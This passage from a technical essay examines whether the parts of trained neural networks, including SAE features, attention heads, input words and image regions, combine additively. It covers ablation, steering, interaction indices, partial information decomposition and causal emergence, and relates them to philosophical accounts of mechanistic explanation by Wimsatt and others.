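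Wimsatt recommends this kind of comparison between decompositions. The readout is more aggregative over SAE features than over their mixtures, so its additivity depends partly on which parts are chosen. But even with the mixtures, no more than 18 percent of the variance was unexplained, so the later layers must respond fairly additively to changes of this kind, whichever directions the experimenter uses.

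Another possible cause of the SAE features' advantage is that one feature is responsible for nearly all of the effect. The readout then has only two typical values, depending on whether that feature is present, and a first-order model can fit any two values perfectly, however nonlinear the network is. A rotation spreads the same effect over many parts, whose combinations can then produce interactions. SAE features would still be the more convenient parts, but the rotation test doesn't distinguish this case from one in which their low residual comes from many features acting independently.

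### Earlier layers and more features

Residuals are usually larger when the features come from earlier layers. Ma and colleagues compared early and late layers for three behaviors in each of the three models. SAR₁ was lower at the later layer in eight of the nine comparisons. For name copying in Mistral, it was 0.177 at layer 8 and 0.020 at layer 24. The exception was name copying in Llama, where it rose from 0.200 at layer 8 to 0.256 at layer 27.

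One possible reason is that later SAEs find features that combine more simply. Another is that less of the network remains after a late layer, so there are fewer nonlinear operations in which features can interact. The residuals of random rotations also fell in eight of the nine comparisons, which suggests that the shorter remaining computation is at least part of the explanation. However, this would not explain the rise in Llama. In both models with complete measurements for number comparison, the residual also rose at the last layer tested, after falling at first.

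How additive features appear therefore depends on the layer tested. At the earliest layers tested in the three main models, the residuals ranged from 0.11 to 0.32, several times the values in the table.

In Gemma-3 1B, raising the number of features from 6 to 20 also increased SAR₁, from 0.046 to 0.087 for number comparison, from 0.055 to 0.069 for the name task and from 0.021 to 0.032 for name copying. These increases are modest, considering that the number of pairs grew from 15 to 190. However, an activation often has many more than 20 active features, and the experiment holds all the others constant. It also changes only one token position at one layer, so it can't detect interactions between features at different tokens or depths.

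Smaller changes also look more additive, as Wimsatt warned about local approximations. When the researchers removed only half of each contribution, SAR₁ fell in eight of nine settings. In a separate comparison of six SAEs at one layer, an SAE's accuracy in reconstructing the activation was almost no guide to how well the first-order model predicted the direction of an effect. SAR₁ was a better guide, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.43, but partly because both measures are computed from the same model's errors on the same subsets.

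### Steering

Researchers also use features to steer a model, by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream whether or not the feature was active. Ma and colleagues took 16 directions that another group had published for improving Llama-3.1 8B's answers on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. They measured accuracy on 1,400 questions under 1,024 combinations of the directions. They fitted their statistical models to half of the combinations and tested them on the other half.

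| Measure, on new combinations | First-order model | Pairwise model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance left unexplained | 0.6424 | 0.3891 |
| Rank correlation with actual accuracy | 0.5874 | 0.7790 |
| Weighted share of pairs in the wrong order | 0.1444 | 0.0606 |

Here individual effects explain only about a third of the variance, and adding the pairwise terms still leaves a substantial part unexplained. Testing each direction alone and combining the best ones would often produce a poor combination.

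The contrast with the earlier results has several possible causes. Removing features that are already present moves the activation between its original state and a reduced version of it, whereas steering can move it to states that the prompt would never produce. The 16 steering directions also belong to 16 different layers, so each one changes the stream to which the next is added. In this way they resemble heads in series more than features at a single site. Finally, the experiment measures accuracy, and an answer can switch from wrong to right only when the combined effect of the steering is large enough. The experiment changes all of these at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

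The result is also less stable than the others. In five of the 14 subject areas, the pairwise model had a higher residual than the first-order model; in law, the residual rose from 0.77 to 0.93. Each area has only 100 questions, and accuracy within an area may be too coarse to estimate 137 coefficients. A smaller sample of combinations of 16 directions gave an overall first-order residual of 0.78 instead of 0.64.

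Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, describe an interaction among three features in Qwen3-1.7B that is visible in the model's text. The features were labeled "philosophy of mind", "AI disclaimers", and "wonder and the cosmos". Suppressing any one of them left practical answers intact, such as a soup recipe or instructions for changing a tire. Suppressing all three, each by the same amount, produced grammatical sentences with placeholders where the ingredients and tools should have been.

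Some of this may be due to how far the activation moves. The three directions are nearly perpendicular, so together they push the activation 1.9 times as far as one alone, and a network that still works after one push might fail at twice the distance. As a control, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used random directions that distorted the residual stream by the same amount. A strict detector found placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers with the three features suppressed, but in only 6 of 2,400 with random directions, so the choice of direction matters. Pushing a single feature equally far is a closer test of interaction. This gave a different kind of output from the three together, but with so few answers the comparison is only suggestive.

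Larger groups of features can sometimes combine almost independently. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) found groups of features that were active together across the layers of Gemma 2 2B and represented a concept, such as China, or a relation, such as "capital city". When asked for China's capital, the model answers "Beijing". Suppressing the China group and amplifying the Nigeria group changed the answer to "Abuja". When the researchers also replaced the "capital city" relation with "language", the answer became "English".

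If the two replacements succeed independently, the success rate for making both should be the product of the separate rates.

| Task | Concept only | Relation only | Product | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Word translation | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Verb changes | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The success rates for country facts closely match the product. Those for translation fall somewhat short of it, which suggests that the replacements interfere with each other. For verbs, most of the joint successes came from asking for the word's first letter, where replacing both the verb and the relation succeeded more often (0.79) than replacing only the verb (0.57). The product is a rough benchmark because the rates are averages over many different words, but it is the natural one for success rates, as multiplication was for amplifier gain.

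### Words and image regions as parts

Another line of research divides the input into parts instead of the network. The question is then whether the output for a whole sentence or image is the sum of what its words or regions contribute. Much of this work comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which uses a quantity from game theory called the Harsanyi interaction, also known as the Möbius interaction. For a set S of input parts, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, define it as

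I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) [v(T) − v(∅)], summed over all subsets T of S,

where v(T) is the network's output when only the parts in T are visible, and v(∅) is its output when it can see none. Suppose a network that scores the positivity of a review gives 0 when both words of "never fails" are hidden, −1 for "never" alone, −2 for "fails" alone and +2 for the phrase. The individual terms are −1 and −2, and the interaction is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. It is like an AND gate, because it contributes its 5 only if both words are visible.

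For any set of visible input parts, the network's output equals the constant v(∅) plus the sum of the interactions within that set. Like the theorem about joint effects of heads, this is an algebraic identity that holds whatever the network computes. An input with ten parts has 1,024 masked versions, and 1,023 interactions plus a constant can reproduce any 1,024 numbers. The substantive claim is that only a few of the interactions are large.

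Zhang's group has reported this pattern in many kinds of network, including image classifiers and language models. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) counts an interaction as salient if it is more than 5 percent the size of the largest one, and finds only about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input. But a low count doesn't guarantee that these interactions account for most of the output. An input with ten parts and 50 salient interactions has 973 others. If each were just below the threshold and all had the same sign, they would add up to nearly 49 times the largest interaction. The group also reports that a few interactions closely reproduce the outputs for masked inputs, which is better evidence than the count.

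Ren and colleagues try to explain the pattern by proving that interactions must be sparse if the network has none above a certain order, its average confidence rises as more of the input becomes visible, and its confidence doesn't fall too sharply when parts are hidden. These conditions concern the network's behavior on incomplete inputs, so the proof doesn't depend on a particular architecture. The condition on order assumes much of the conclusion, but it has some empirical support. In tests on OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, high-order interactions were usually close to zero. A task such as parity would violate these conditions, since hiding any one part can reverse the answer.

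Sparse interactions are not necessarily meaningful. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023), also from Zhang's group, treats salient interactions as concepts but concedes that no theory ensures they match human concepts.

### Sparse in which terms?

Whether a function has few interactions also depends on the terms used to write it. The main alternative to the Harsanyi form is a Fourier transform for on-off inputs, which Ma and colleagues' theorem about variance also uses. Each Fourier term depends on whether the number of visible parts in a given set is odd or even. The table compares the number of nonzero terms, including any constant, for four functions of ten inputs.

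| Function | Harsanyi terms | Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the inputs | 10 | 11 |
| AND of all ten | 1 | 1,024 |
| OR of all ten | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| Parity of all ten | 1,023 | 2 |

The Harsanyi form represents AND with a single term but needs every available term for OR, although an OR gate is no more complicated than an AND gate. The redundancy among backup heads would therefore appear as a great many interactions in this form. As with features, whether there are few interactions depends on both the function and how it is divided up.

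*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) uses the Fourier form partly because small measurement errors stay small in it, whereas the Harsanyi form can amplify them. The method searches for interactions among up to about 1,000 inputs. It hides inputs in planned patterns that sort the unknown terms into groups, so that each measurement gives the total for a group. If one term dominates a group, the way the total changes sign between patterns shows which inputs that term involves. The method then subtracts the term and repeats the search. With 100 inputs, it takes about 20,000 runs of the model to find interactions of up to five inputs, even though there are about 75 million sets of exactly five.

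Some of the interactions are easy to interpret. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score each word separately assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails" individually, while SPEX identifies the phrase as an interaction. When a model described a picture as a dog playing with a basketball, image regions containing the dog and the ball contributed more together than separately, whereas different parts of the dog were partly redundant. For a question about 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among the three sentences people had marked as necessary for the answer.

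The relevant evidence for sparsity is how well a short list of terms predicts the model's output when new, randomly chosen parts of the input are hidden. Kang and colleagues measure this by the share of variance explained, which for the best additive model is 1 − SAR₁. SPEX improved on methods without interactions by up to about 20 percent. The shortness of its lists is not evidence of sparsity, because SPEX can find only sparse explanations. The small share of possible terms it uses isn't evidence either, because a text of 500 words has about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ possible terms, and any list that fits in a computer is a minute fraction of them. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if the underlying function isn't sparse.

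Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of model runs about tenfold by using a further regularity. They found that large interactions usually come with large terms for their subsets, so an important triple tends to contain important pairs. Their measure of this pattern was always above 80 percent across two tasks. This is less impressive than it sounds because the measure includes single inputs, whose only subset is the constant term, so a list with a constant and no interactions would score 100 percent.

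ProxySPEX first trains a set of decision trees to imitate the language model's responses to masked inputs, then extracts the interactions from the trees. For movie reviews of 256 to 512 words, about 200 Fourier terms, fewer than the number of words in many of the reviews, reproduced the language model's outputs as well as the full set of trees did. An additive model stopped improving as it received more data, while the model with interactions continued to improve, so sampling error alone does not explain the additive model's lower accuracy. However, the trees work poorly on functions with a few high-order interactions and no large lower-order ones, as Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations.

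These tests support a fairly short list of interactions for sentiment, question answering and image captions when about half of each input is missing. A random mask of a 256-word review nearly always leaves 104 to 152 words visible. A list that predicts the model's response to such fragments may miss an interaction that matters only when almost the whole text is present, because hardly any test inputs are that complete.

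Butler and colleagues also applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with accuracy on history questions as the readout. They set combinations of heads to zero in layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for a larger share of the variation in the later layers, whereas Ma and colleagues usually found less interaction among features at later layers. These results are compatible because the studies used different parts of networks, readouts and tasks, but they do not show whether networks in general become more additive with depth. In all three groups of layers, deleting the heads chosen using the model with interactions left accuracy higher than deleting those chosen using an additive model.

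## Statistical measures of synergy and emergence

Researchers can also look for emergence without removing parts, by measuring statistical relations among a system's states. One family of measures, partial information decomposition, quantifies the information that several parts provide together but none provides alone. Another, causal emergence, tests whether causal relations can be stronger in a coarse description of a system than in a detailed one. Neither matches Wimsatt's sense of "emergence" exactly.

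### Information from two sources

The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. In 2010, Williams and Beer proposed splitting the information that two sources carry about a target into redundancy R, which either source provides, unique information U₁ and U₂, which only one provides, and synergy S, which requires both:

I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

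I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

When the two inputs to XOR are fair and independent, knowing one leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each input alone gives 0 bits of information about the output. Both together determine the output and give 1 bit. If no component can be negative, the redundancy R and the unique information U₁ and U₂ must all be zero, and the whole bit is synergy.

Most cases are less clear because three equations can't determine four unknowns. A common solution is the minimum mutual information (MMI) definition, which sets R to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y) (Riedl and Rosas, 2026, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*). The table applies this definition to four functions of two fair, independent inputs. The last column gives the interaction term for removing the inputs when both start at 1.

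| Output | Bits from one input | Bits from both | Synergy (MMI) | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | +2 |
| AND | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.50 | −1 |
| OR | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.50 | +1 |
| Sum | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0 |

AND and OR have the same synergy because swapping 0s and 1s in the inputs and output turns one into the other, and mutual information doesn't depend on how values are labeled. Removing an input by setting it to 0 does distinguish them. When both inputs are 1, removing one changes the output of AND, which requires both, but not the output of OR, since the remaining input is enough.

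The sum has as much synergy as XOR, although it is the standard case of an aggregative property. Knowing one term of a sum leaves the total uncertain, so the terms give more information together than separately. Wimsatt's linearity condition instead concerns whether one term changes the effect of the other. A different definition of redundancy wouldn't remove this mismatch between synergy and linearity. The equations fix S − R at 0.5 bits for the sum, so its synergy is at least 0.5 bits unless redundancy can be negative.

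The opposite mismatch occurs when two heads always carry the same random bit and the output is their OR. Either head alone gives 1 bit about the output, and so do both together, so there is no synergy. Yet removing either head changes nothing while removing both loses the output, which violates linearity. If the output were their AND, removing either head would destroy it, but every recorded value would be the same as with OR, so no statistic of those values can distinguish the two networks.

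Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behavior is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. By that standard, the pair of backup heads is not emergent. One of the tests they describe concerns a property V of the whole and subtracts what each part predicts about V's future from what V predicts about its own:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(part now; V later)

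A positive Ψ indicates emergence. Suppose a heap contains two stones, each weighing 1 or 2 kilograms with equal probability, and their weights never change. The total weight gives 1.5 bits of information about its own future, and each stone's weight gives 0.5 bits about that future total. Ψ is therefore 1.5 − (0.5 + 0.5) = +0.5, so the heap's total weight counts as emergent.

### Competing definitions of redundancy

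Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition and find no consensus. Some of the properties researchers want from a definition provably contradict one another, so no definition can have them all.

The best-known test case has two independent coins as sources and a record of both as the target. Intuitively, each coin provides one unique bit. But Williams and Beer's original definition, I_min, assigns one bit of redundancy to the coins even though they are unrelated. The equations then leave no unique information and one bit of synergy. MMI gives the same result.

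To measure what they call emergence capacity in systems that change over time, Riedl and Rosas take the current states of two units as sources and their joint future state as the target. If two coins lie on a table, their future state is a copy of their current one. With MMI, the synergy is one bit, so the coins pass the test even though they are unconnected.

The number of components in a partial information decomposition grows from 4 for two sources to 18 for three, 7,579 for five and nearly 8 million for six. The components can also fail to add up to the total information. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) constructs two three-source systems with identical components but different total information. Researchers therefore often analyze pairs of sources and average the results, but this can miss larger interactions, such as the parity of three inputs, for which every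 pairwise synergy is zero.

### Small networks that learn several tasks

In an early application, *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) measured synergy in networks with one or two hidden layers of ten neurons. They used pairs of neurons in a layer as the sources and the next layer's joint activity as the target, and reported synergy as its average share of the total information.

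In one experiment, recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, learned to judge which of two stimuli was stronger. Each network learned two tasks, which used either the same set of inputs or different sets. When training alternated between the tasks, networks with different input sets developed more synergy. Training them on one task and then the other produced less synergy and lower accuracy, because they partly forgot the first. With a shared input set, the training schedule made little difference.

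Other networks computed XOR or copied one of two inputs. Deleting the most synergistic neurons first did more damage than deleting the least synergistic first, especially for XOR. The 2024 version of the paper reports the same pattern in networks with twice as many neurons. Randomly switching off neurons during training increased redundancy, and the copying networks trained this way kept working until more than half of their neurons were deleted. This supports Lad and colleagues' suspicion that such training helps make GPT-2 robust, although these networks were far smaller than GPT-2.

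The deletion result may partly reflect how active the neurons were. A neuron that never fires has no synergy with any other, and deleting it changes nothing. Proca and colleagues obtained consistent results with I_min and MMI, but this is weaker support than it seems, because both definitions mishandle independent coins.

### A synergistic core in language models

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied a related method to Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and to DeepSeek V2 Lite. The prompts covered six kinds of task, from correcting grammar to writing dialogue, and each model generated 100 tokens per prompt. At every token, the researchers recorded the length of each attention head's output vector. (For DeepSeek they used its experts, parallel subnetworks of which only some run on each token.)

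For every pair of heads, they then measured the synergy and redundancy that persisted from one token to the next. They ranked the heads by average synergy and by average redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other. Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, while those in early and late layers were mostly redundant. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually.

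The researchers also tested whether the ranking predicted which parts mattter to behavior:

- **Ablation.** Removing heads or experts in order of synergy changed the predicted probabilities more than removing them in random order, in all four models tested.
- **Noise.** Adding random noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25 percent of heads lowered accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, more than disturbing random heads did. Disturbing the redundant heads did the least harm.
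- **Further training.** Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved more from reinforcement learning when only the more synergistic half of its heads could change. With five runs per condition, the advantage was about 1.4 standard deviations over a random half and 5.0 over the redundant half. Supervised training on worked solutions showed no significant difference.

The first two tests are interventions, and they show that high-scoring heads are important. They don't test linearity, which would require checking whether the heads' joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Aghilar and colleagues measured that difference by switching heads on and off. Depth may also explain some of the results. The high-scoring heads are concentrated in the middle layers, whereas the random sets come from the whole network, so a fairer comparison would use random heads from the same layers. The standard deviations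 describe variation between runs, so a difference of 5.0 standard deviations need not be a large gain in accuracy.

The scores use the length of a head's output and discard its direction. A head that writes (3, 0) and one that writes (−3, 0) get the same value, although they push the stream in opposite directions. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that using length is a simplification. They also give I_min as their definition of redundancy, so heads that are each steady over time but unrelated to one another might look synergistic, as the coins do. Simulating such heads would show whether this affects the ranking. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses Bertschinger and colleagues' definition instead, so its synergy values are not directly comparable.

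*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) reports redundancy among triples of first-layer heads in GPT-2 and BERT, which agrees with the pattern in early layers. Its score for pairs of heads equals the mutual information between them, which is never negative, so the score can't be used to tell whether a pair is synergistic.

### Causal emergence

The theory of causal emergence, which Erik Hoel and his co-authors introduced in 2013, compares descriptions of the same system at different scales. It uses effective information (EI) to measure how strong the causal relations are at each scale. EI is the mutual information between a system's current state and its next state when the system is set to each of its n states equally often. EI divided by its maximum, log₂ n, equals determinism minus degeneracy. Determinism is high if each state has a predictable successor,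 and degeneracy is high if many states lead to the same successors. A system shows causal emergence if a coarser description has a higher EI than the most detailed one.

Suppose a marble lies under one of three cups, and at each step someone moves it to a cup chosen at random, possibly the same one. In a fourth state there is no marble, and none ever appears. If all four starting states are equally likely, the next state has 2 bits of uncertainty. Once the current state is known, the remaining uncertainty is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, for the three states with a marble and zero for the fourth, which averages 1.19 bits. The EI is the difference, 0.81 bits. A coarser description records only whether there is a marble. Each of its two states always leads to itself, so its EI is 1 bit.

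| Description | States | EI (bits) | EI as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cup separate | 4 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Two cups merged | 3 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Marble or no marble | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The original theory considered only the scale with the highest EI. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) instead follows a path from the most detailed description to a coarse one and measures the gain at each scale. Using the measure in the last column, merging two cups adds 0.17 and merging the third adds 0.42.

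Critics object to setting every state equally often. A quarter of the interventions leave no marble in the detailed description, but half do in the coarse description. If the share is a quarter in both, the coarse description also has an EI of 0.81 bits, so the whole gain in bits comes from changing how often each situation occurs. The last column would still favor the coarse description, but only because a description with fewer states has a lower maximum EI. Hoel acknowledges the criticism of EI, although the new theory still treats the states at each scale as equally likely.

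Hoel's method is interventional in principle, but its units are states of the whole system rather than components, so nothing in it corresponds to exchanging two parts. Its results can differ from Wimsatt's in both directions. The number of marbles is the sum of the numbers under the cups and meets all four of Wimsatt's conditions, yet it is causally emergent. A circuit that replaces the first of two bits with their XOR and keeps the second is not causally emergent, even though the new first bit depends on an interaction between the old ones. Each of the circuit's four states leads with certainty to a different state, so its EI is already the maximum of 2 bits and no coarser description can exceed it.

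*Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) considers the original EI unsuitable for trained networks because they are deterministic functions. It instead treats a network's output as the center of a bell curve whose width is the network's average error, so the result depends on that assumed noise. A search for coarse descriptions can also return a useless one, since, as *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* (2022) points out, a description that discards all the information can have a high EI merely because nothing in it changes.

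*Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (2020) measured EI by feeding random perturbations into the layers of networks that classified flowers and handwritten digits. EI changed mainly when the loss was falling. This connects a layer's causal structure with learning, but it is not evidence of causal emergence, which requires comparing fine and coarse descriptions of the same network.

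### Levels that predict themselves

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, ask when a higher level can be described without the lower one. They give the example of a program that computes c = a + b, where the value of c depends on a and b but not on what individual electrons in the computer are doing. They distinguish three ways a level can be self-contained. A level is informationally closed if its own history predicts its future as well as the full history of the lower level does. It is causally closed if setting its variables is enough to guarantee outcomes at that level, and computationally closed if it contains the processing that produces its behavior.

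In *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, Rosas (2025) counts a level as emergent if it is informationally closed. The number of marbles qualifies, because knowing which cup holds the marble doesn't help predict whether there will be one later. Rosas proves that such levels arise from symmetry. If swapping certain parts, such as the cups, leaves the rules of change the same, then a description that doesn't distinguish those parts is informationally closed. Interchangeable parts, which count toward aggregativity for Wimsatt, are thus a source of emergence for Rosas. Both accounts can be right about the marble, because Wimsatt's concerns how a total depends on its parts, while Rosas's concerns whether the total's future depends on anything besides its present value.

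Rosas's main neural example is a Hopfield network, an early model of memory that settles from a partial pattern into a stored one. Its 400 neurons stored the letters G, J and R in all their rotations and reflections. Each neuron's state is +1 or −1. The network's similarity to a stored pattern is calculated by multiplying each neuron's state by the pattern's value for that neuron, then averaging the results. This score adds up over neurons, but it is emergent in Rosas's sense. Descriptions based on the symmetries, such as one that records the letter but not its orientation, predicted their own state 250 steps later much better than random groupings of the same size did.

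This network's weights were calculated with a formula from patterns chosen for their symmetry, so Rosas knew in advance which descriptions to try. Ordinary training provides no such guide, and symmetries of this kind are probably rare in transformers because few of their parts are exactly interchangeable. A readout can also fail Wimsatt's conditions without forming a closed level. For example, the margin on the name task depends on interactions among heads, but a model's past margins predict its later ones much less well than its full activations do.

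## Whether interaction makes part-by-part explanation incomplete

The parts of trained networks often change one another's contributions, so it is tempting to conclude that nobody can fully explain a network part by part. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A part-by-part explanation says what each part contributes, independently of the other parts.
2. In a trained network, what a part contributes often depends on which other parts are present.
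3. A list of independent contributions therefore leaves some of the network's behavior undetermined.
4. An explanation that leaves some of the behavior undetermined is incomplete.
5. Part-by-part explanations of trained networks are therefore incomplete.

The experiments on heads and features support premise 2. Premise 4 sets a high standard, but lowering it would only change how much incompleteness someone accepts. Most of the disagreement comes from premise 1, because "part by part" can mean adding up individual effects, describing the parts together with their organization, or characterizing each part in isolation. The argument shows that adding up individual effects is incomplete, but not that describing the parts with their organization is, because that kind of explanation doesn't require the parts to contribute independently. Whether characterizing each part in isolation is incomplete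 depends on what someone wants to know about the parts.

### Adding up individual effects

An explanation that gives one number per part is incomplete when the parts interact, and the SAE Additivity Residual measures how much it leaves out. In the main feature-removal experiments, the best additive model typically left 1.5 to 8.2 percent of the variance unexplained, but it left 64 percent unexplained in the steering experiment.

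Removing parts one at a time may give worse predictions than these figures suggest, because the residual is what an additive model fitted to many combinations of parts leaves unexplained. In the AND network with both inputs on, removing either input lowers the output by 1. Adding the two drops predicts an output of −1 with both inputs off, but the true output is 0. The other three predictions are right, so the mean squared error is 1/4. That is more than the variance of 3/16, so always guessing the average output would be more accurate. The best additive model leaves only a third of the variance unexplained, but single removals don't provide enough information to find it.

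A small residual also depends on what the experimenter holds constant. Geneticists model some traits as sums of contributions from several genes, but Wimsatt points out that these contributions add only because many other genes supply the normal background: "To worry about the intensity or additivity of eye pigment, you need eyes!" Similarly, the 16 features in the removal experiments had nearly additive effects while the weaker features, the other tokens and all the later layers stayed in place.

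Organization can even produce additivity. In meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, each egg or sperm normally receives exactly one chromosome of each type. Wimsatt calls this a complicated adaptation that makes inheritance look more aggregative than it is. He compares it to a computer, which can add numbers accurately without being a mere aggregate of its parts. A network may likewise need an intricate mechanism to make its features combine additively, and a residual of zero would not explain that mechanism. In the "Aunt Sally" attribution graph, for example, the edges add up exactly, but the graph doesn't show how attention finds the name.

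An additive approximation can still be worth using, and Wimsatt describes two ways to handle its errors. An investigator can look for the conditions under which it is accurate. This draws attention to what the parts depend on, but the investigator may then mistake those conditions for the system's real nature. Alternatively, the investigator can decide how much accuracy the purpose requires and choose a method to match. A 5 percent residual may be acceptable for choosing between two sets of features, but not for guaranteeing that no combination of removals reverses an answer.

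### Parts together with their organization

A circuit diagram shows parts and how they connect. Wimsatt argues that a system's behavior can be fully explained in terms of its parts without being an aggregative function of them.

In the XOR network, for example, the inputs' individual effects explain none of the variance in the output, yet the formula y = x₁ + x₂ − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives every output and shows that the interaction arises in the ReLU term.

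Philosophers who study mechanisms, including Stuart Glennan and Carl Craver, treat interaction between parts as a normal feature of mechanisms. Glennan defines a mechanism as a complex system that produces its behavior "by the interaction of a number of parts" (quoted in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza, 2026). Scientists who call themselves emergentists mostly accept explanation by parts as well. According to *Reduction, Emergence and the Metaphysics in Science* (Gillett, 2025), both sides of the current scientific debate hold that lower-level parts, with their activities and properties, fully compose higher-level things.

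Craver nevertheless holds that a mechanistic explanation should be complete, specifying every causally relevant part and operation without gaps or placeholders. Rabiza concedes that explanations of deep networks usually don't meet this standard, because they describe a computation and leave out the hardware that performs it. Rabiza therefore calls them "mechanism sketches", which omit some structural details on purpose, and argues that sketches are enough for most attempts to explain AI systems.

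This defense doesn't cover missing interactions. An explanation can usually omit the chip a network runs on, because changing the chip hardly changes the network's answers. But someone who omits the interaction between the name movers and their backups will predict a drop of 0.67 when both groups are removed, instead of the actual 1.30. A sketch that omits such an interaction is inaccurate as well as abstract, unless the omission is marked.

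Researchers can test whether an explanation captures a mechanism's organization by rebuilding the mechanism from it. *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kästner and Crook, describes a case from the image classifier InceptionV1. Chris Olah and colleagues studied a group of curve-detecting neurons that spans five early layers and has about 50,000 parameters. They found that simple edge-like detectors combine into early line detectors, which combine into line and early curve detectors, which in turn combine into curve detectors. One of the researchers then set a network's weights by hand to follow this description. The rebuilt detectors responded to the same images much as the originals did.

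If the description had left out an important interaction, the rebuilt circuit should have responded differently to at least some of the images. A list of ablation scores can't pass this kind of test, because it doesn't include the connections between parts. However, the result covers only one circuit in the early layers and doesn't show that anyone could rebuild the whole classifier this way.

### Parts in isolation

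In Levins's composed systems, unlike his evolved ones, an investigator can learn everything about each part by studying it alone. A trained transformer is a composed system in one strict sense. An attention head's weights and formula determine its output for any set of incoming vectors, and no other component changes that rule. Name mover 9.9 had an effect of 2.58, 0.29 or −0.05 depending on the experiment, but its weights were the same each time.

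Gillett distinguishes two views of nature. On the Simple view, parts obey the same laws or principles in all conditions. On the Conditioned view, parts sometimes behave differently from how they would if the laws of simpler systems applied everywhere. His possible examples of the latter include electrons in superconductors and proteins in cells. Attention heads fit the Simple view, because the same incoming vectors produce the same output whatever else is in the network. The surrounding network changes what a head receives and what effect its output has, but not the rule it follows, so interaction among heads is not a case of the emergentist slogan "Parts behave differently in wholes" as Gillett understands it.

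That rule doesn't show what the head does for the network. A head in the small GPT-2 reads vectors of 768 numbers. There are far too many possible vectors to test, and the ones that occur depend on the text and the earlier components. The head has the role "copies the remaining name" only if other heads mark the repeated name and later computation uses the copy. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, therefore recommend looking "down, around and up", a phrase from the philosopher William Bechtel. To understand a part, a researcher must find out what it contributes to the behavior of the larger system. A trained network resembles an evolved system in this respect, because the roles of its parts developed together.

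It isn't clear which features to isolate as parts, because different SAEs divide the same activations differently. Wimsatt points out that boundaries matter in electronics too, since a random cut through a resistor or capacitor produces pieces that don't perform like the original.

He also asks whether intuitions from engineered systems are adequate for evolved ones. His own method combines several descriptions of a system, each of which divides it into different parts. The investigator then has to work out how the variables in one description affect those in another. For a transformer, one description could divide the computation into heads and MLPs, and another could divide it into features. The investigator would then work out which heads and MLPs write and read each feature.

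Relying on a single description can hide what an investigator is looking for. Wimsatt's example is group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on groups of organisms. Theorists built models from genes and individuals, using standard simplifications, one of which was equivalent to assuming that groups did not exist. The models then showed no significant effect of group selection. Studying one head while holding all the others constant can hide cooperation among heads for the same reason.

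### The cost of a complete account

An explanation can include interactions by adding terms for pairs, triples and larger groups of parts. The table shows how many coefficients this takes, including the constant.

| Interactions included | 16 features | 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 145 |
| Pairs | 137 | 10,441 |
| Up to triples | 697 | 497,785 |
| Up to groups of four | 2,517 | 17,676,661 |
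| All | 65,536 | about 2 × 10⁴³ |

Interaction terms that involve more parts also take more runs of the network to measure. Measuring the interaction between two parts in one setting takes four runs, one with both parts, two with a single part each, and one with neither. Three parts take eight runs, and each additional part doubles the number.

The full table for 16 features has an entry for every combination, so it is complete for that prompt and readout. But it is a poor explanation, because it leaves no combinations to predict and doesn't show why the entries have their values. The pairwise model has only 137 coefficients, which researchers fitted to 256 combinations. It is slightly inaccurate, but it can predict the readout for tens of thousands of unmeasured combinations.

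The number of terms does not reliably indicate whether an interaction can be explained. If the output is 1 when an odd number of 16 features are on, no pairwise model predicts it at all, but one sentence describes it completely. Similarly, "these heads contribute more when the name movers are missing" accounts for many interaction terms at once. A long list of terms can be explanatory if a short mechanism generates it, but otherwise each added term is another fact that needs explaining.

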